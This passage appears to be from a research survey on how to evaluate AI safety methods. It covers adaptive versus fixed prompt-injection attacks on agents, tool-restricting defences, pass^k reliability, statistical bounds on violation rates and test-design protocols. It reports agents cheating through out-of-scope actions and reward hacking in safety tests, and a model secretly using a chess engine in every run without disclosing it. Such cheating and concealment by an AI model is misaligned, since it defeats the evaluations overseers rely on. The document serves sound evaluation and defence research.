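Trying the original text 64 times would succeed on at most 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ of tasks, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. This limit assumes that every task is equally vulnerable, and repetition achieves less if some are more vulnerable than others. For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, most of the increase must therefore come from changing the text. For Sonnet 5, repetition alone could in principle explain all of it. The starting rates are imprecise, since 0.49% is only five tasks, but even if the true rate were 1%, repetition could raise GPT-5.5's success rate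 to at most 47%.

The ranking also changed. GPT-5.5 looked safest against the original text, but Sonnet 5 was clearly safest against the adaptive attack. Kimi K2 came close to the best result in the fixed test but had the worst in the adaptive one.

The result of a test with an adaptive attacker also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying, so a resistance rate is hard to interpret without the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget.

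Fixed text is still a fair test of one threat, an attacker who writes a single message and sends it to many people without knowing which agents will read it. *RAISED* (2026) limits its claims about a new defence to this case. It also reports trying an adaptive attack, but against most of the defended models the attack program never succeeded often enough to learn anything. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness, since a stronger attack program might have succeeded.

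### Defences that don't depend on the wording

Some defences restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. In AgentDojo's tool filter, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks for a summary of the calendar, the agent keeps the calendar search tool but not the email tool, so malicious text in a calendar entry can't make it send an email, however the text is worded.

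The filter reduced attack success to 7.5%. It can't help when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's, which is true of 17% of the items. If the model always chose only the tools it needed, no planted text, however persuasive, could succeed on more than that 17%. A fixed test is more informative about such a defence because researchers can work out the defence's worst case from the design. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

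Progent, another defence of this type, checks the agent's tool calls against a policy outside the model. *AutoDojo* tested five defences against which the fixed attack had a very low success rate, and its adaptive attack succeeded more often against all of them except Progent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that adapting the attack didn't help against Progent. Over three runs, the attack's success rate averaged 4.2% with the standard text and 2.6% with the adapted text.

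A single hand-written attack is weak evidence, and the lower number may only mean that the adapted text was worse. But the two studies used different attacks, and their results were consistent. With the defense, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in the Slack setting and from 56.3% to 28.5% in the workspace, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

### Safe in all k runs

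Even when the environment and the planted text stay the same, an agent may behave safely in one run and unsafely in the next. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced a measure of this, written pass^k and pronounced "pass hat k". It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If researchers run each of M tasks n times and the agent succeeds cᵢ times on task i, the estimate is

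$$\text{pass}^\wedge k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n, are all successes. For example, if an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, eight runs picked at random are all successes 20% of the time, so this task contributes 0.2 to pass^8. With k = 1, the formula gives the average success rate. The better-known pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k runs. It suits programming tasks, where a user can test several attempts and keep the one that works, whereas an airline customer gets only one attempt.

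In *τ-bench*, the agent handles orders or flight bookings under a set of company rules while a second language model plays the customer. Every run of a task starts with the same database and customer instructions, so runs differ only in the messages sampled from the two models. In the original tests, GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its chance of solving the same retail task in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%.

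The same formula works for safety if a run without a violation counts as a success. If an agent has a 95% chance of being safe in each run of every task, and the runs are independent, its chance of being safe in all eight runs of a task is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Another agent could have the same average but always fail on 5% of the tasks and never on the others, in which case it would be safe in all eight runs on 95% of the tasks.

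| | 5% risk on every task | Certain failure on 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in 1 run | 95% | 95% |
| Safe in all 8 runs | 66% | 95% |
| Safe in all 50 runs | 8% | 95% |

The first agent fails on different tasks each time, so one successful run of a task is little evidence that the next will succeed. Researchers can find the second agent's failures by running each task once, because it fails on the same tasks every time, and can then try to fix them. If researchers switched off the agents' randomness, every agent would look like the second.

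### How much agents vary between runs

Recent studies have measured this variation in task success more than in safety. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software bugs. *E-Bench* (2026) ran 11 models three times each on tasks that require exact changes to a product's data.

| Agent | Test | Runs (k) | Solved in at least one | Average run | Solved in all |
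|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Software bugs | 5 | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Software bugs | 5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | *E-Bench* | 3 | 87.6% | 73.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | *E-Bench* | 3 | 83.0% | Over 66% | 57.6% |

On 29% of the *E-Bench* tasks, Kimi-K3 succeeded in some of its three runs and failed in others. With a 73.8% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only 40% of them in all three runs. Real agents therefore fall between the two patterns in the earlier table, with some failures that recur and others that occur in only some runs.

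In the coding study, two runs of the same agent on the same bug usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small difference then led to different approaches. Temperature could also change the average score. With one of the two harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the bugs at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. A safety team that tests an agent at temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore be testing a noticeably different agent from the one customers use.

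Repeating runs doesn't always reveal much. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, groups its tasks by the kind of decision they require. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents solved no task in all three runs, and the best agent solved 11%. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra got the same result in every run of a task, while GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable. The number of repeats a test needs therefore depends on both the agent and the type of task, and researchers can't know it until they have repeated some runs.

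### A repair that seemed impossible

Training adds variation that repeated tests of one finished agent can't detect. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) tried to correct faults in a 35-billion-parameter web agent. They used copies of five websites with frozen clocks and started every run from an identical state. On the copy of Indeed, a job site, the agent never clicked the remote-work filter because it treated the filter as already on.

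In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey reported that further training produced the correct click 0 times out of 14, and concluded that training couldn't fix this fault. They then repeated the training with five seeds and tested each resulting agent on screens from new runs. The five agents made the correct click on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the screens, so Sahu and Pandey withdrew their conclusion. The study measured only whether agents clicked the filter, and an agent can do that and still fail to finish the search. It did not measure safety.

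Retesting the same trained agent on the same screens gave the same score, so more tests of the fourth agent would have given 0% again. In a larger experiment on the same fault, with three sets of training data and eight seeds for each, the choice of data accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. Much of the rest came from differences between training runs that should have been identical. One configuration scored 5% when it was first trained and 86% when it was retrained without changes.

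The deterministic websites ruled out the environment as the cause, but they didn't make whole tasks repeatable. On the copy of LinkedIn, the repaired agent sent a connection request with a note in 8 of 20 runs that all began from the same state. The unrepaired agent did so in none of 15.

Sahu and Pandey also found a fault in their harness. Their server reloaded the model before every run, and two tests of the same configuration gave 5 successes out of 5 and then 0 out of 5. The problem went away once they kept the model loaded. If they had run only one test, they could easily have mistaken its result for a property of the agent.

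### Failures per run, per scenario and per attempt

Published safety results use different units, which makes them easy to misread. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, uses several. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. For chemical and biological misuse, it gives the chance that safeguards fail in one attempt.

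*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the reward-hacking test runs each variant of a scenario five times. It describes the scores as percentages of scenarios, which can't be right, because GPT-6.2 Astra's score is 0.8% and one scenario out of 25 would already be 4%. An agent that cheats in one run out of five in every scenario would score 20% counting runs, but 100% counting scenarios.

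An average over scenarios also doesn't show whether an agent cheats consistently in a few scenarios or occasionally in many. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% (interval 1.2% to 7.8%). An agent could get about that score by always cheating in one scenario or by having a 4% chance of cheating in each. If every scenario were run eight times, the first agent would stay honest in all eight runs of 96% of scenarios, and the second in all eight runs of 72%. Five runs are enough to notice a scenario in which an agent always cheats, but an agent that cheats 10% of the time has a 59% chance of not cheating in any of the five.

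In Gray Swan's public red-teaming results, the success rate differs widely depending on whether it is counted by message or by participant. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of these broke a model's safeguards. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) broke a model's safeguards at least once.

The UK's AI Security Institute also counts by run. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs of the institute's cybersecurity tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute defines cheating as any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal, and its tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. Repetition can raise such figures. When the American institute repeated its prompt-injection attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by the software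 company Weights & Biases.

Repeating a prompt doesn't show how much the result depends on its wording. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess and left a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out relying on anything but the model's own thinking, and the model used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs are few, and a model that still used the engine a third of the time would have a 13% chance of producing that result. But all 20 runs of the first prompt gave the same result, so a researcher who looked only at the variation between them would have considered the result conclusive.

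## What an evaluation protocol should require

Researchers could have caught most of the faults in the preceding cases with a few extra runs or a fuller log. A protocol for testing a safety method should require those runs and records in advance, and each requirement needs a check that a reader can repeat.

### State which sources of randomness are on

A published safety test should list every source of variation, from action effects to the tested system's own sampling, along with the setting used for each. Without that list, a reader can't interpret a violation rate of zero. For an Atari game, the test should report the repeat probability of sticky actions, not just the version label.

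Researchers can check the list with two short experiments. First, they run one policy twice with the same evaluation seed. If the records differ, something the seed doesn't control is varying. Then they run the policy with 20 different seeds and look for quantities that never change. To check action effects, they return the simulator to one saved state and repeat one action under each seed.

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, recommend that papers describe an environment's transitions in full, including any stochasticity. They reviewed 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, and 18 (27%) left unclear how actions change the state, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the environment was deterministic. Only 27 (41%) fully defined their states, actions, transitions and rewards. The review covered papers from leading venues or with many citations,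 so less prominent work may be worse.

### Show that the test layouts are new

*Auditability Is Not One Property* uses separate seed ranges for training, testing and calibrating its method. It numbers training episodes starting at 10,000 times the training seed and test episodes starting at 20 million.

The simulator should record each layout it uses, and researchers should publish the lists of training and test layouts and confirm that they share no entry. Separate seed ranges don't prove this, because a harness can convert two different seeds to the same scenario, as happened in MetaDrive. Where positions vary continuously, exact matches are rare, so a better check is the distance from each test layout to the nearest training layout.

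An evaluation protocol should treat tuning as training. If researchers try eight penalty weights on the test layouts and keep the best, they have fitted the method to those layouts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI bodies, recommends three separate sets of test items. Evaluators explore with two to five items, tune on perhaps 70–80% of the rest, and use the remainder only for the final result. The guide describes tuning on the final test data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

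A stricter solution is for someone other than the developer to hold the test data. NIST began a programme of this kind in August 2026, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). Developers submit models for testing on data they haven't seen, initially for image analysis.

### Run enough independent episodes

Suppose a system completes n independent episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate were p, the chance of that record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

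$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Final tests commonly use 20 episodes, but 20 episodes without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of one in seven. A single accident in n episodes raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, so one accident in 3,000 episodes gives a bound of 0.16%.

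The sample size in the formula is the number of independent draws from the conditions the claim covers. If researchers run 3,000 episodes on 50 layouts, and the layout alone decides whether the agent crashes, they have 50 draws and a bound of 5.8%. They should report the number of distinct layouts next to the number of episodes.

### Report a curve over noise levels

An evaluation protocol should require researchers to plot their results against noise level, from zero to past the level expected in use. If it requires results at only one level, they can choose one that suits their method.

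The table gives the chance of falling into the trench in the earlier 20-step example, for the route along the edge and the route one cell further away.

| Chance of a slip per step | Edge route | Second route, fixed moves | Second route, stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 18% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 9% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% | 4% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% | 16% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 99% | 77% |

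The three policies are indistinguishable without noise, and hard to tell apart at 30% noise if the test is small. The differences are large at noise levels in between. The curve also lets a reader with a different floor look up the relevant row.

Software for such tests already exists. *RobustRLlib* (2026) compares learning algorithms under 44 separate perturbation settings and nine more that combine several changes. Some of its charts plot the rate of safe episodes against task performance, with one point per algorithm. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) can add random disturbances to safety tasks.

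As in the early Atari experiments, evaluators should also plot the curve for a reference method that doesn't rely on determinism, to show how much of any decline comes from the task becoming harder.

### Replay the actions without observations

A cheap diagnostic shows whether a test requires an agent to react at all. It needs no further training.

1. Record the agent's actions in one successful episode.
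2. Replay them with the same evaluation seed. The result should be identical, which confirms that the log is complete.
3. Replay them with new evaluation seeds and ignore all observations.
4. Run the agent normally on those new seeds and compare the two sets of results.

If the replay passes about as often as the agent in step 4, the test doesn't show whether an agent is reacting or repeating memorised actions. The new seeds are essential because any properly seeded simulator, however noisy, reproduces a recorded episode when the seed is reused. *Auditability Is Not One Property* uses the second step alone, to verify that a recorded run took place.

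With a 2.5% slip rate on the second route beside the trench, replaying a slip-free episode 100 times would produce about nine falls, while the agent that steps back would fall about once. Without slips, neither would fall, and the researchers would know to change the test before drawing any conclusions from it.

It helps to vary noise and layout separately. Replaying recorded actions on the same layout with new noise tests whether the agent must respond to disturbances, while replaying them on new layouts tests whether it must find its way. An agent that recognises a map and follows a stored route will beat the replay on new layouts, but only the test with new noise would reveal that it doesn't respond to disturbances.

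The protocol should also score the replay on the task. Suppose an email agent ignores a planted instruction, and the researchers replay its tool calls in a new inbox. Planted text can't change those calls, so the replay gets a perfect safety score, but it will give the wrong answer about the new inbox.

An agent isn't necessarily unsafe if the replay passes, since open-loop control suits some tasks, such as making simulated robots walk using oscillators. A failed replay shows only that the test rewards some kind of reaction, not that the agent reacts well.

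### Separate training runs from test episodes

Suppose a researcher trains five agents with different seeds and tests each in 100 episodes. Four never break the safety requirement, and the fifth breaks it in 50 episodes. The overall violation rate is 10%. If the researcher treats the 500 episodes as independent, the 95% interval is about 7% to 13%.

That interval is right for a claim about these five agents, but too narrow for a claim about the training method, because the next agent may be like the first four or like the fifth. To estimate the uncertainty about the method, the researcher should bootstrap the training runs: draw five agents at random with replacement, average their violation rates, repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the averages. A third of the draws leave out the bad agent and about 6% include it at least three times, so the interval runs from 0% to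 30%.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues mainly recommended this kind of interval in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). When a benchmark has several tasks, they resample the runs within each task and then combine the results. They checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm on 26 Atari games. Intervals from three runs per game were too narrow, but ten runs worked well. A safety study with a single environment can't pool data from 26 tasks, so it may need more runs.

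The bootstrap fails when every run is clean, because resampling zeros gives an interval of zero width. The formula for clean episodes then applies, with training runs counted instead of episodes. Five clean runs are compatible with a method that produces a bad agent 45% of the time. A two-sided interval has a slightly higher upper bound for the same number of runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), for example, gives a two-sided interval of 0% to 7.1% for an outcome that occurs in none of 50 training runs.

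*CRAX* (2026), a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning, shows how much a few extra runs can reduce the margin of error. Its developers trained each method with 20 seeds in eight environments. The margin of error on the final score was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, with little improvement after that. On two tasks, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

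Researchers can also blame training for variation that comes from the test. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with five seeds and used 32 answers per problem to decide which of 1,023 maths problems were hard for it. The lists of hard problems differed between training seeds, but lists from two evaluations of a single model differed 81% as much. Testing one finished agent a second time would reveal such variation with little extra work.

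Both kinds of variation matter for safety, and *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures for each. A table with one row per training run, giving its seed, episodes, violations, mean cost and task progress, would let readers calculate either.

### Report tails and task progress beside means

An average cost can hide one disastrous episode in fifty, so a safety report should also give the violation rate and the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes. Chan and colleagues apply the same tail measure across training runs to describe the worst agents a method produces. They found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

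Safety researchers should be careful with Agarwal and colleagues' popular advice to use the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. It gives stable rankings of game scores, but for the five agents above it would discard most or all of the evidence that one of them is dangerous. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest charting the full distribution of scores, which keeps that evidence.

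Researchers should report task progress in the same table as safety results, because a car that never moves has few collisions. They can check for this problem by running a policy that does nothing through the same harness. If that policy matches the new method on safety, the safety score alone is not evidence that the new method is better than doing nothing. Researchers should measure progress as a physical quantity, such as distance travelled, rather than use the training reward.

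### Test language models as people will use them

The sampling settings, system prompt and safeguards in the test should match those in deployment. A mismatch can reverse a result. *Auditability Is Not One Property* extracted rules from agents that sampled their actions, then tested the combined rules with agents that always took the most probable action. Choosing rules by confidence did worse than choosing them at random. When the rules were rebuilt to match the test setting, choosing by confidence did better.

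Each request needs several answers, and researchers should distinguish the average rate of harmful answers from the rate for a single request. If a model gives ten harmless answers to each of 300 requests, its average rate of harmful answers to those requests is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. For any one request, however, the same confidence level only supports a rate below 26%.

A protocol has to use the same judge for every method and model, and keep the judge's version, instructions and temperature fixed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to an older open model 100 times each, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases found at least one unsafe answer for every request, while a language model that assessed the content found one for half of them. The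 researchers recommend defining success explicitly, allowing every method the same number of answers, validating the judge and reporting failures over repeated requests.

The harness should save every answer and verdict so that another team can apply a second judge to the same answers and compare both judges' verdicts with human labels on a sample.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The International Network's July guide builds on that draft.

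In another 2026 report, AI 800-3, NIST analysed results from 22 frontier language models with a statistical method that separates the sources of variation in scores. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a third document, an August draft that sets out four stages for organisations to design their own tests. That flexibility suits varied applications but leaves the choice of test conditions to the organisation.

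Car safety testing goes further in varying test conditions. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has tested automatic emergency braking since 2014. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues explain that manufacturers can tune a system to a few fixed test points, which may then make it perform worse after small, realistic changes. In trials before the new rules, adding traffic cones beside the road or moving a parked car greatly weakened the response of some systems that had scored well in the standard test. Their summary of these trials covers only four vehicles.

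Euro NCAP's 2026 rules therefore widen the ranges of speed and impact position and add "robustness layers". For braking behind a slowing car, the number of speed combinations rose from one to eleven, and the number of impact positions from one to seven. Under *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), a pedestrian may walk at 8 km/h or start 3 metres instead of 4 from the point of impact, with a rubbish bin, a parked car or oncoming headlights nearby.

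| Requirement | International Network, language models | Euro NCAP, automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| State the conditions | Record sampling settings, provider, model version and full logs | Fixed distances, speeds and objects for each variation |
| Keep the test separate | Separate sets for exploring, tuning and final testing | Random choice from a published list of variations |
| Vary the conditions | Make the test resemble actual use | Wider ranges, plus one robustness layer per scenario |
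| Repeat | Several trials per item | Randomly selected checks of the manufacturer's predictions |
| Look beyond the mean | Worst-case statistics when assessing risk | One result below the prediction fails the layer |
| Require basic performance | Compare with published scores to catch faulty set-ups | No robustness points without half the standard points |

The International Network's guide and Euro NCAP's protocol both have gaps. The guide excludes red-teaming, tests of tool-using agents and tests of how models tend to behave, which together make up much of safety testing. It refers readers to other documents for agents. Euro NCAP gives about 80% of the points in its two main groups of tests to the standard range and only 10% to robustness layers, so a manufacturer loses few points by ignoring those layers. It relies mainly on the manufacturers' own data for rain, glare and similar conditions.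 Publishing a list also encourages manufacturers to tune their cars to every item on it, although that is harder than tuning to a single point.

### What published papers report

Small numbers of training runs have been normal for years. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper in one earlier review used five seeds or fewer. In the same review, ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings were split into two groups of five, and the two average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues still found three to ten runs typical.

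Practice varies in robustness and safety research. *Robust Gymnasium* mostly used three to five seeds in its own experiments to save computing time. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used ten seeds and reported 99% intervals across them. Its submission checklist includes questions about data splits and error bars, so a reviewer has some grounds to request both. For language models, *The Great Pretender* (2026) states that most jailbreak papers neither fix nor report the temperature.

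McFadden and colleagues found at least two methodological faults in every paper they reviewed, and 5.8 on average, counting partial cases. No one appears to have made a comparable count of how many AI safety papers use held-out layouts or perturbations, so it is unclear whether the cases described earlier are typical.

### Reproducibility, cost and excessive noise

Random tests remain reproducible if researchers log the evaluation seeds, simulator version and resulting layouts. For a commercial language model, which its provider may change, researchers can save the model's answers instead of seeds. Agarwal and colleagues point out that results on fixed seeds don't show how a method would perform on other seeds, and that fixing the seeds may favour some methods. A benchmark can address this by publishing old seeds and drawing new ones for each round.

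Computing time is a more serious difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five training runs on each of 50 Atari games would take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. *Position* (2024) argues that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds. But a team that wants to bound the violation rate of one trained agent needs more test episodes, not more training. In Safety Gym, 3,000 test episodes would take less than a third as much simulated time as one training run with the point robot.

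Pairing reduces the cost of comparisons. If two methods face the same n evaluation seeds, and their results have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

If two methods are tested with the same random noise and their results have a correlation of 0.8, paired tests need a fifth as many episodes as unpaired tests to estimate the difference between the methods with the same precision. The benefit shrinks if the methods soon reach different states and the shared noise no longer affects them in the same way. Pairing does not improve the estimate of either method's own violation rate.

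A test can stop early if the stopping rule is fixed beforehand. Suppose a method passes only if it has no violations in 300 episodes. The team can stop at the first violation, which takes about 20 episodes on average for a method with a 5% violation rate. A method with a 1% rate would pass 5% of the time. The rule would also reject some good methods, since one with a 0.1% rate would fail the test 26% of the time. Extending the test after a violation until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the bound on the violation rate.

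Random selection also saves time. Euro NCAP applies only one randomly chosen layer per scenario. If a car had trouble with three of ten possible layers, one scenario would expose the problem 30% of the time, and five scenarios with independent choices would expose it 83% of the time.

A single training seed is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a test of a method for speeding up text generation. The result varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 percentage points across temperatures, so the researchers could bound the error from one trial. The guide rules out relying on one trial for claims about training improvements or stability, so a claim that a training method reliably produces safe agents needs more than one seed.

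Finally, noise can be so strong that no method could pass. To avoid meaningless levels, researchers can measure the disturbances in the intended setting and mark that range on the curve. Euro NCAP similarly limited some variations because moving the impact position too far would have required cars to recognise an oncoming vehicle unrealistically early. Results beyond the expected range can still be informative. At a 30% slip rate, even the agent that steps back falls into the trench on 77% of its walks, so none of the three policies should be used on a path that slippery.
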